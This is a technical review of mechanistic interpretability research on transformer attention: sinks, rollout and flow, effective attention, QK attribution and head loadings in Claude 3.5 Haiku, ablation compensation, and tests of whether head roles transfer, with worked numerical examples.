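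These results support the idea that heads need a way to switch off, but also show that a model can work without attention sinks. Gating makes attention maps misleading in a new way, because a head can attend strongly to a meaningful word and still add nothing to the residual stream if its gate is closed.

It is unclear how much sinks persist in the newest long-context designs. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI that accepts a million tokens, uses matrix memories in 69 of its 93 layers and gated attention in the other 24. Its developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tested similar designs in four models with about a million parameters each. Gating didn't have its usual effect in these models, but changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Models this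 small are a poor guide to Kimi K3, especially since gating works in much larger ones.

### What the attended position holds

A large weight on a long vector can still mislead if the vector holds information about a word other than the one at its position. In the Zambia example from Luger and colleagues, a head attended from "Ivory" to "a" with a weight of 0.87 because an earlier head had written features for Zambia at the position of "a", not because of the word "a" itself.

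Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Zambia's capital, Lusaka, lowered the weight to 0.10, close to the 0.08 for "Zambia". Across the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. Most countries gave "a" more attention than Zambia did, as expected if the head links places that don't belong together. But 0.27 is far below 0.87, so the mismatch explains only part of the weight from "Ivory".

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much BERT mixes information between positions. They calculated how strongly the vector at each position responds to small changes in each input token. The position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% of this response after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had more influence than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

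Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the closest token in the same sentence. This identified 93% of tokens correctly. A vector can therefore hold mostly context and still identify its own token, and an attention weight doesn't show whether a head uses the context or the token's identity.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to use attention maps to study abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". They collected maps from all layers and heads, using short sentences and simple prompts about relations. They then tested two assumptions people usually make when reading such maps: that a vector in a later layer still corresponds to its original token, and that attention shows the flow of meaningful information.

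By the middle layers, the vectors had much lower cosine similarity to the original embeddings. The researchers also shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The resulting attention maps still appeared to show linguistic relations, which is a good reason not to judge such maps by eye.

However, Abdelhalim and colleagues report figures only for a separate test of embeddings, not for these attention tests, and they give no criterion for when a map looks structured. Some structure should survive shuffling, because many heads attend by position, for example to the previous token. The fall in cosine similarity also doesn't prove that the token's identity is lost. In BERT, looking for the closest input embedding became less and less accurate after layer 4, but the linear map still recovered most tokens from the last layer.

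### Weights that the output does not determine

An attention head processing a long text could produce exactly the same output with different attention weights. Brunner and colleagues proved this for transformers and call such weights non-identifiable.

For example, suppose the copied vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of $(0.2, 0.6, 0.2)$ and $(0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$ both give an output of 2, although the first set puts the most weight on the middle position and the second puts the least there.

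*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also requires that the head's own queries and keys be able to produce the alternative weights, which rules out many of them. If the keys stay the same, a head with 128-dimensional queries and values has 128 query numbers to adjust and 128 output numbers to preserve, so a small change to the query will usually change the output.

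Brunner and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about $(0.14, 0.29, 0.43)$. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaked at the separator token, but effective attention did not. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that heads copy little from the separator token.

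Effective attention is harder to read than ordinary weights because its values can be negative and needn't sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose values form a probability distribution. A more basic limitation is that effective attention can't show where the head attended, because it depends only on the head's output and the copied vectors. In the example, it is highest at the third position even when the head mainly attends to the second.

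### Rollout and flow

To deal with mixing, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace attention back through the layers to the input tokens. They average the heads in layer $l$ into one attention matrix $W_l$ and combine it with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the content that each position keeps in its residual stream:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I.$$

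Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first. The following example uses invented weights for the tokens "chikumbuso", "a" and "Ivory", in that order. In layer 1, "a" gives 0.8 of its attention to "chikumbuso" and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2, "Ivory" gives 0.9 to "a" and 0.1 to itself. Otherwise, each position attends only to itself. The rollout is

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.18 & 0.27 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

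The bottom row shows how much "Ivory" draws on each token. The 0.18 ($0.45 \times 0.4$) for "chikumbuso" comes from the route through "a".

Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow between "Ivory" and each token. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the flow through "a" to "chikumbuso" is 0.40.

| Measure for "Ivory" | "chikumbuso" | "a" | "Ivory" |
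|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Both methods show the indirect route to "chikumbuso" that the raw weights miss. The flow values add up to more than 1 because the flow method calculates each one separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention, rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each token in turn and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. In the first layer, raw attention did better, with 0.69 compared with 0.32 for the other two. In a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, all three methods had correlations below 0.15 with the gradients, so the improvement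 doesn't carry over to every model.

Rollout and flow still use attention weights to measure how much information moves. They don't account for the copied vectors, the MLP layers or any later erasure of that information, and they don't show whether a token supports the output or counts against it. Averaging the heads also hides a specialised head among many idle ones.

The resulting error can be large when the first token is an attention sink. Suppose that in each of six layers, every later position gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to itself. At those positions, rollout assigns the first token a share of $1 - 0.55^6$, or 97%, even if the heads copy nothing from it. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that both methods favour early tokens in decoders, where the mask hides later ones, and recommend correcting for this.

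*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also gives the same result whichever output one wants to explain. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder, rollout scored 23.1 for average precision on a question-answering dataset. AtMan's own method, which changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but only as an approximate description of how attention passes information along, separate from what happens to the model's vectors.

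### Moving attention and measuring the effect

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tests whether shifting a model's attention changes its behaviour. It starts from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context across a clause. Average attention falls quickly with distance, and in GPT-2 it is 92% lower at 80 tokens than at 5. If the relay tokens work through the attention they receive, giving them more attention should help the model use distant context.

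The researchers added a constant of up to 2 to these tokens' scores in every head, before the softmax. At the highest setting, average attention to the tokens rose by 16–24% relative to its original level, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B.

| Model | Runs | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
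| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | About 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's computation without driving it, but their experiment is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They checked the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so attention may not have increased at the longer distances where they found no benefit. The increase they measured was also surprisingly small, given that adding 2 to a score multiplies $e^{\text{score}}$ by 7.4.

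The outcome measure is also unclear. The table shows changes in "degradation", which the researchers define as the fall in attention with distance rather than a loss of accuracy, so the experiment may have measured behaviour only indirectly.

A second experiment did measure behaviour. The models read four facts about people with invented names, then were tested on whether they ranked the right name above the other three. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

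| Model | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya write that the difference between LLaMA and OPT is the opposite of what the fall in attention would predict. The figures show that it fits the prediction, because OPT keeps more of its attention at long range and also retrieves more names. Three models are too few to establish a relationship between long-range attention and retrieval, but these results don't count against one. Within OPT, however, accuracy rose from 36% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while attention fell. This is hard to interpret because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

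The researchers also inserted commas at clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. They infer that function tokens help through the information in their residual streams, regardless of how much attention they receive. But they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

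All the models had at most 3.2 billion parameters and processed at most 512 tokens. The intervention also changed every head in the same way, which could hide opposite effects in different heads.

When Ye and colleagues gave a similar boost only to the tokens that retrieval heads ranked highest, results on long texts improved. Moving attention to positions that hold what the model needs can therefore change its behaviour. Dangal and Shakya's experiment doesn't rule this out, because it boosted every article, preposition and punctuation mark regardless of content.

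## What tests show what a head does?

An attention pattern records where a head attended in one text. To use it as evidence about the model's answer, researchers also need to know why the head attended there, what it copied, and whether the answer depended on it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) tested this kind of dependence by switching off heads in a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but switching off the first had about five times the effect of switching off any other head in the model, while switching off the second had almost no effect.

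### Graphs with fixed attention patterns

Researchers at Anthropic trace a model's answer with attribution graphs. Each node is a feature at one position, and each edge measures how much one feature contributed to another. In the original version, the researchers held the attention weights fixed, so that one feature's influence on another through the heads was linear and therefore easy to calculate.

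The fixed-pattern graph shows what the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and chose "B". The graph had a direct edge from the option "B" to the answer "B". That edge could look much the same if the model didn't know the date and preferred the second option. Kamath and colleagues say that on many prompts, the choice of where to attend is the crux of the computation, and a graph that leaves it out is useless. The original graphs also added up the contributions of all heads, so researchers couldn't tell which heads had carried the information.

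### Splitting an attention score into features

The newer method uses the fact that an attention score multiplies the stream at one position by the stream at another. A sparse autoencoder describes the stream at position $i$ as

$$x_i = b + \sum_m z_{im} f_m + e_i,$$

where $f_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $z_{im}$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant vector, and $e_i$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Substituting this for both vectors in the score gives

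$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_m \sum_n z_{im}\, z_{jn}\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e.$$

Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature. These terms and the remaining ones add up to the score. If the model normalises the stream first, the researchers replace that step with a linear approximation. In models with rotary encoding, part of the score also depends on the distance between the two positions.

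The table applies this to the question about the war, with invented numbers.

| Query side, at the end of the prompt | Key side | At "1776" | At "1945" | At "1865" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice answer comes next | Correct answer | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant | Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A multiple-choice answer comes next | A year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Attention weight** | | 0.045 | 0.91 | 0.045 |

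The pair in the third row adds 1 at every option, so it contributes to the score at "1945" without affecting the weights. A long list of contributions can include many like this. The weight at "1945" can also change while the contributions there stay the same. If "1865" also had a score of 4, for example, the weight at "1945" would fall to 0.49.

QK attribution therefore explains scores but not how positions compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have to look for the important competitors by hand. In an example from Luger and colleagues, a head might attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise, just by giving the first kind higher scores. Looking at one pair of positions at a time wouldn't reveal that rule.

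*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) partly solves this by applying a softmax to the scores between features, which shows how much of one feature's attention would go to each of the others. But a real text contains only some of these features, in particular combinations, so the actual shares may differ.

Another way to split a score doesn't need an autoencoder. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare queries with keys that match them in one respect and keys that don't:

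$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\,].$$

If everything else is the same on average, the difference contains only the match's contribution. A standard matrix factorisation then gives the directions involved. In heads in Llama 3.1 8B that find which box an object is in, order in the list took up two or three dimensions and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping both parts between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention from the correct box to the other one, while swapping random parts of the same size had a negligible effect.

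Lee and colleagues could also divide each score into parts due to order and the object's identity, plus an unexplained remainder. Because the researcher has to choose the feature in advance, the method can only confirm reasons for attending that the researcher already suspects. In heads that pick out items of a given category, such as fruit, exchanging the category directions moved only some of the attention, so those heads must use other information too.

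### Which heads carried the information

To find out what a head's attention contributed to the answer, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings. Suppose feature $m$ at position $j$ influences feature $n$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The part of that influence that passes through head $h$ is

$$\text{loading}_h = z_{jm}\, z_{in}\,\big(f_n^\top W_{OV}^h f_m\big)\, a_{ij}^h.$$

For example, with activations of 2 and 3, an OV term of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.9, the loading is 2.7. A second head with a weight of 0.95 but an OV term of 0.01 has a loading of only 0.06. Both heads attend strongly to the same position, but the second copies almost nothing that matters for this edge. The method selects heads by their loadings, then uses QK attribution to explain why those heads attended.

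The formula applies only to features in adjacent layers. Over longer distances, information can pass through chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer has 32 heads and the information can also stay in the stream, there are about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ routes through ten layers, even ignoring the choice of positions in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the stream with features after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. With this method, influences through MLP layers are no longer linear, so the explanation may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

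The same team has also tried multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe as preliminary work. A multi-token transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an attention layer in three stages:

1. An encoder finds features at each source position.
2. Each feature moves to later positions according to its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.
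3. A decoder turns the features that arrive into an output vector.

The mixture shows which heads a feature relies on. In an 18-layer model, features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads. But because the transcoder uses the original model's attention patterns, it can't show how those patterns arise.

Another approach retrains the model so that fewer heads are involved. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that training GPT-2 further for sparse attention reduced the number of heads needed to account for 90% of the influence between features by a factor of 3.4, and the number of pairs of positions by a factor of 16.1. The resulting explanation is simpler, but it applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

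### How Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "1945"

Kamath and colleagues found that a fairly small set of heads carried the letter "B" to the answer. These heads' attention scores came mainly from a "correct answer" feature on the key side. On the query side, the constant term gave the heads a general tendency to attend to correct answers, and a feature for multiple-choice questions strengthened that tendency. The OV circuit then copied the label of the chosen option.

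To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features at option B, on the key side of these heads. In two other versions of the test, they also added those features at option A or option C. They took the resulting changes in the model's answer as confirmation of the mechanism. This test is more informative than removing the heads because it checks whether moving the features these heads are thought to attend to can shift the answer to a particular wrong option.

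The experiment explains how the model selected an option it had already marked as correct, but not how it identified the right date. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the end of the war in the question. But the parts of the stream that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct obscured how information from the question reached the option.

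### How it checked that bananas are yellow

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the prompt has "red" instead. Kamath and colleagues found that two sets of heads compared the colour with the banana directly, attending from the colour word back to "banana". They found no clear evidence that the model recalled the colour of bananas and compared it with the colour in the question.

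| | "Yellow" | "Red" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the concordance heads | Raised by the match | Lowered by the mismatch |
| Score of the discordance heads | Lowered by the match | Raised by the mismatch |
| Resulting feature | Plausible properties of things | Discordant statements |
| Answer | Yes | No |

Without QK attribution, these two cases would be hard to tell apart, because in both graphs the features that led to the answer received their input from fairly generic features at "banana". The cases differed in which heads carried that input, and therefore in the QK circuits.

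The researchers then intervened on the "yellow" prompt by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of both sets of heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". In further tests, scaling the output of even a single concordance or discordance head could flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect.

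Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger interventions than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a statement only if several checks succeed, but reject it if any one fails. Alternatively, many disturbances may make a true statement look wrong, which would make a flip to "No" weaker evidence than a flip to "Yes". Attention did shift in opposite directions in the two sets of heads, which fits the proposed mechanism.

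The same heads also helped check sums. In a prompt about whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query-side feature for numbers five apart matched the "5" on the key side. With "6" in place of "5", the contributions changed sign. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which don't depend on features, were consistent with this result. They were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. It remains unclear which other properties these heads can compare and exactly what information their OV circuits turn into a judgement.

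### The same heads on ordinary text

Labels such as "concordance head" are based on a few prompts, and Kamath and colleagues warn that they don't expect a head to have only that role in other contexts. Even labels based on attention alone depend on the sample. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) classified heads by how much they attended to the previous token, to the first token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. Between different samples, 77–87% of heads received the same label.

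Luger and colleagues examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. An earlier study had found that one of these heads helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The queries, keys and outputs for the three functions formed separate clusters, so the functions appear to be distinct inside the head as well.

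A head whose job looks simple can still have unexpected limits. When the researchers tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the QK attributions for individual examples had shown this cut-off.

The head that selected the answer in the multiple-choice task also had a broader, apparently related role. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. In texts with sentiment labels or dialogue, it again attended to content the model had marked as relevant and copied something from there. The features differed each time, but the head's key matrix mapped them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single general function, but they are not fully convinced because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough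 to test on every text.

A third head tends to attend between places that don't belong together, as in the Zambia example. The researchers wrote 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city, compared with 20% expected by chance. The head's parameters fit this behaviour. A country and its own cities have similar vectors in the residual stream, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average is −0.47, while the average for cities in other countries is close to zero.

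On ordinary text, however, this rule only partly explained the head's behaviour. Some examples weren't about places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. The 98% measures how reliably the rule holds in sentences designed for it, not how much of the head's activity it covers. McDougall and colleagues measured that coverage for the copy suppression head, which is a stronger kind of result.

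A single head may not be the right unit to study, because one head can have several jobs and one job may also be spread over several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each transcoder feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. *HydraHead* (2026), however, argues that a single head is a meaningful unit, citing a study that divided 26 heads of GPT-2 small into seven roles on the task of completing a sentence with the right name.

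In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its matrices into many simple pieces and trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any input. The model must still work when the researchers remove any combination of the others, including the combinations most likely to cause damage. In the attention layers, the pieces usually spanned several heads. For instance, one pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

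The evidence for large models is less certain. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention features are spread across heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a large language model. Even if a feature that combines heads performs better, the combination may be a convenient summary rather than something the model uses as a unit.

### How compensation distorts ablation

Even when a head has a clear role, switching it off may not show how much it contributes, because other heads may compensate. Other heads apparently compensated in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, where researchers had to intervene on fewer than half as many heads when they froze the other heads' attention patterns.

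Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of "Sally", and head B adds 1.5, but only when A is off.

| Intervention | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| Switch off A | 0.5 |
| Switch off A and freeze B's attention pattern | 2 |
| Switch off both | 2 |

The first result measures what the model loses without A, and the second measures what A contributes in the intact model. Someone who ran only the first test would underestimate A and might also conclude that B normally helps.

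Freezing attention patterns can hide a head's effect, because the head may normally work by changing where later heads attend. In an induction circuit, for example, switching off the early head would seem to do almost nothing if the later head's pattern were frozen. Comparing frozen and unfrozen runs is therefore more informative than using either alone.

The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's normal output. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value on their dose scale, where 1 is the normal signal and −1 the reversed one. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's activity on a statement and on its opposite, $\Delta$ is the activity on the opposite minus that on the statement, and $v$ is the replacement value, the dose is

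$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

The table uses an invented neuron with an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart.

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 5, an average over other texts | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Setting this neuron to zero doesn't remove its signal, because an activity of 0 points to "false" even more strongly than the usual 2 does. The ablation therefore more than reverses the signal on the true statement and doubles it on the false one. Averaging the effects over both statements could make the neuron look unimportant.

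Testing one component at a time can also miss effects that components produce together. In the models where two neurons carried the true/false signal, Ahmad and colleagues found that making small changes to both had a larger effect on later components than the two separate effects added together. When they changed only one, the other still carried part of the signal.

### A stress test of head roles

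Researchers often assign a role to a head when ablating it harms a behaviour, its output contains relevant information, and restoring that output repairs the harm. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks whether such a head also carries a reusable piece of the computation. For example, if the head stores "add these times", inserting its output while the model processes a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

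The study tests versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters on simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The table covers one promising case, a group of five heads that Qwen uses for time arithmetic. Effects are changes in the natural logarithm of an answer's probability.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Set the five heads' outputs to zero | The correct answer fell by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question |
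| Decodable | Train a simple classifier on head outputs | It identified the kind of question in 77–91% of cases across Qwen's selected groups |
| Reversible | Restore the leading head's normal output | This repaired 82% of the damage at prompt positions and 6% at answer positions |
| Transferable | Insert the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The addition answer rose by 1.209 |

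In the last result, the probability of the addition answer more than tripled, but the increase was not specific to addition. Inserting the output from another prompt with the same operation as the target raised that answer even more, by 1.338. The head's output therefore moved general information about the prompt.

Quirke reports eight examples of heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and in which restoration at prompt positions repaired most of the damage. All eight failed the fourth test. In some, the transferred output had almost no effect or lowered the probability of the expected answer. In others, the controls had an effect similar to that of the transferred output.

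This may be partly because the test is demanding. The target prompt still contains the word that indicates subtraction, and heads outside the patch can still read it. The leading head in the Qwen example is also in the first layer, where it can read only embeddings, so it is unlikely to hold a finished representation of the operation. A head can help build such a representation without carrying all of it.

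Quirke checked the method with function vectors, directions that researchers compute from examples of a task and add to a prompt to make the model perform it. When the prompt left the task open, adding a known function vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. When the prompt specified the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero. The heads were tested in this second, harder situation, so their failure doesn't prove that they carry no reusable state.

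In one of three training runs, a small transformer trained to add and subtract formed a compact representation of the operation. Inserting that representation changed the answer in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control. This shows that overriding an explicit instruction is possible in principle, but the experiment used a residual stream vector rather than a head's output.

A further test checked for such a representation in Qwen's residual stream, using expressions such as $(a + b) \times c$. The direction separating addition from subtraction was easy to identify, but adding it to the residual stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. The 95% confidence interval for that success rate extends to 10.9%, which rules out a large effect at the chosen layer but not a small one. The full set of controls for attention heads covered only about 8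 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type.

Other internal states do transfer, such as the reference to a drink that Prakash and colleagues copied between stories. They replaced the whole residual stream at the final position, whereas Quirke's test of head roles moved only the selected heads' outputs. The residual stream combines the outputs of many heads and MLP layers.
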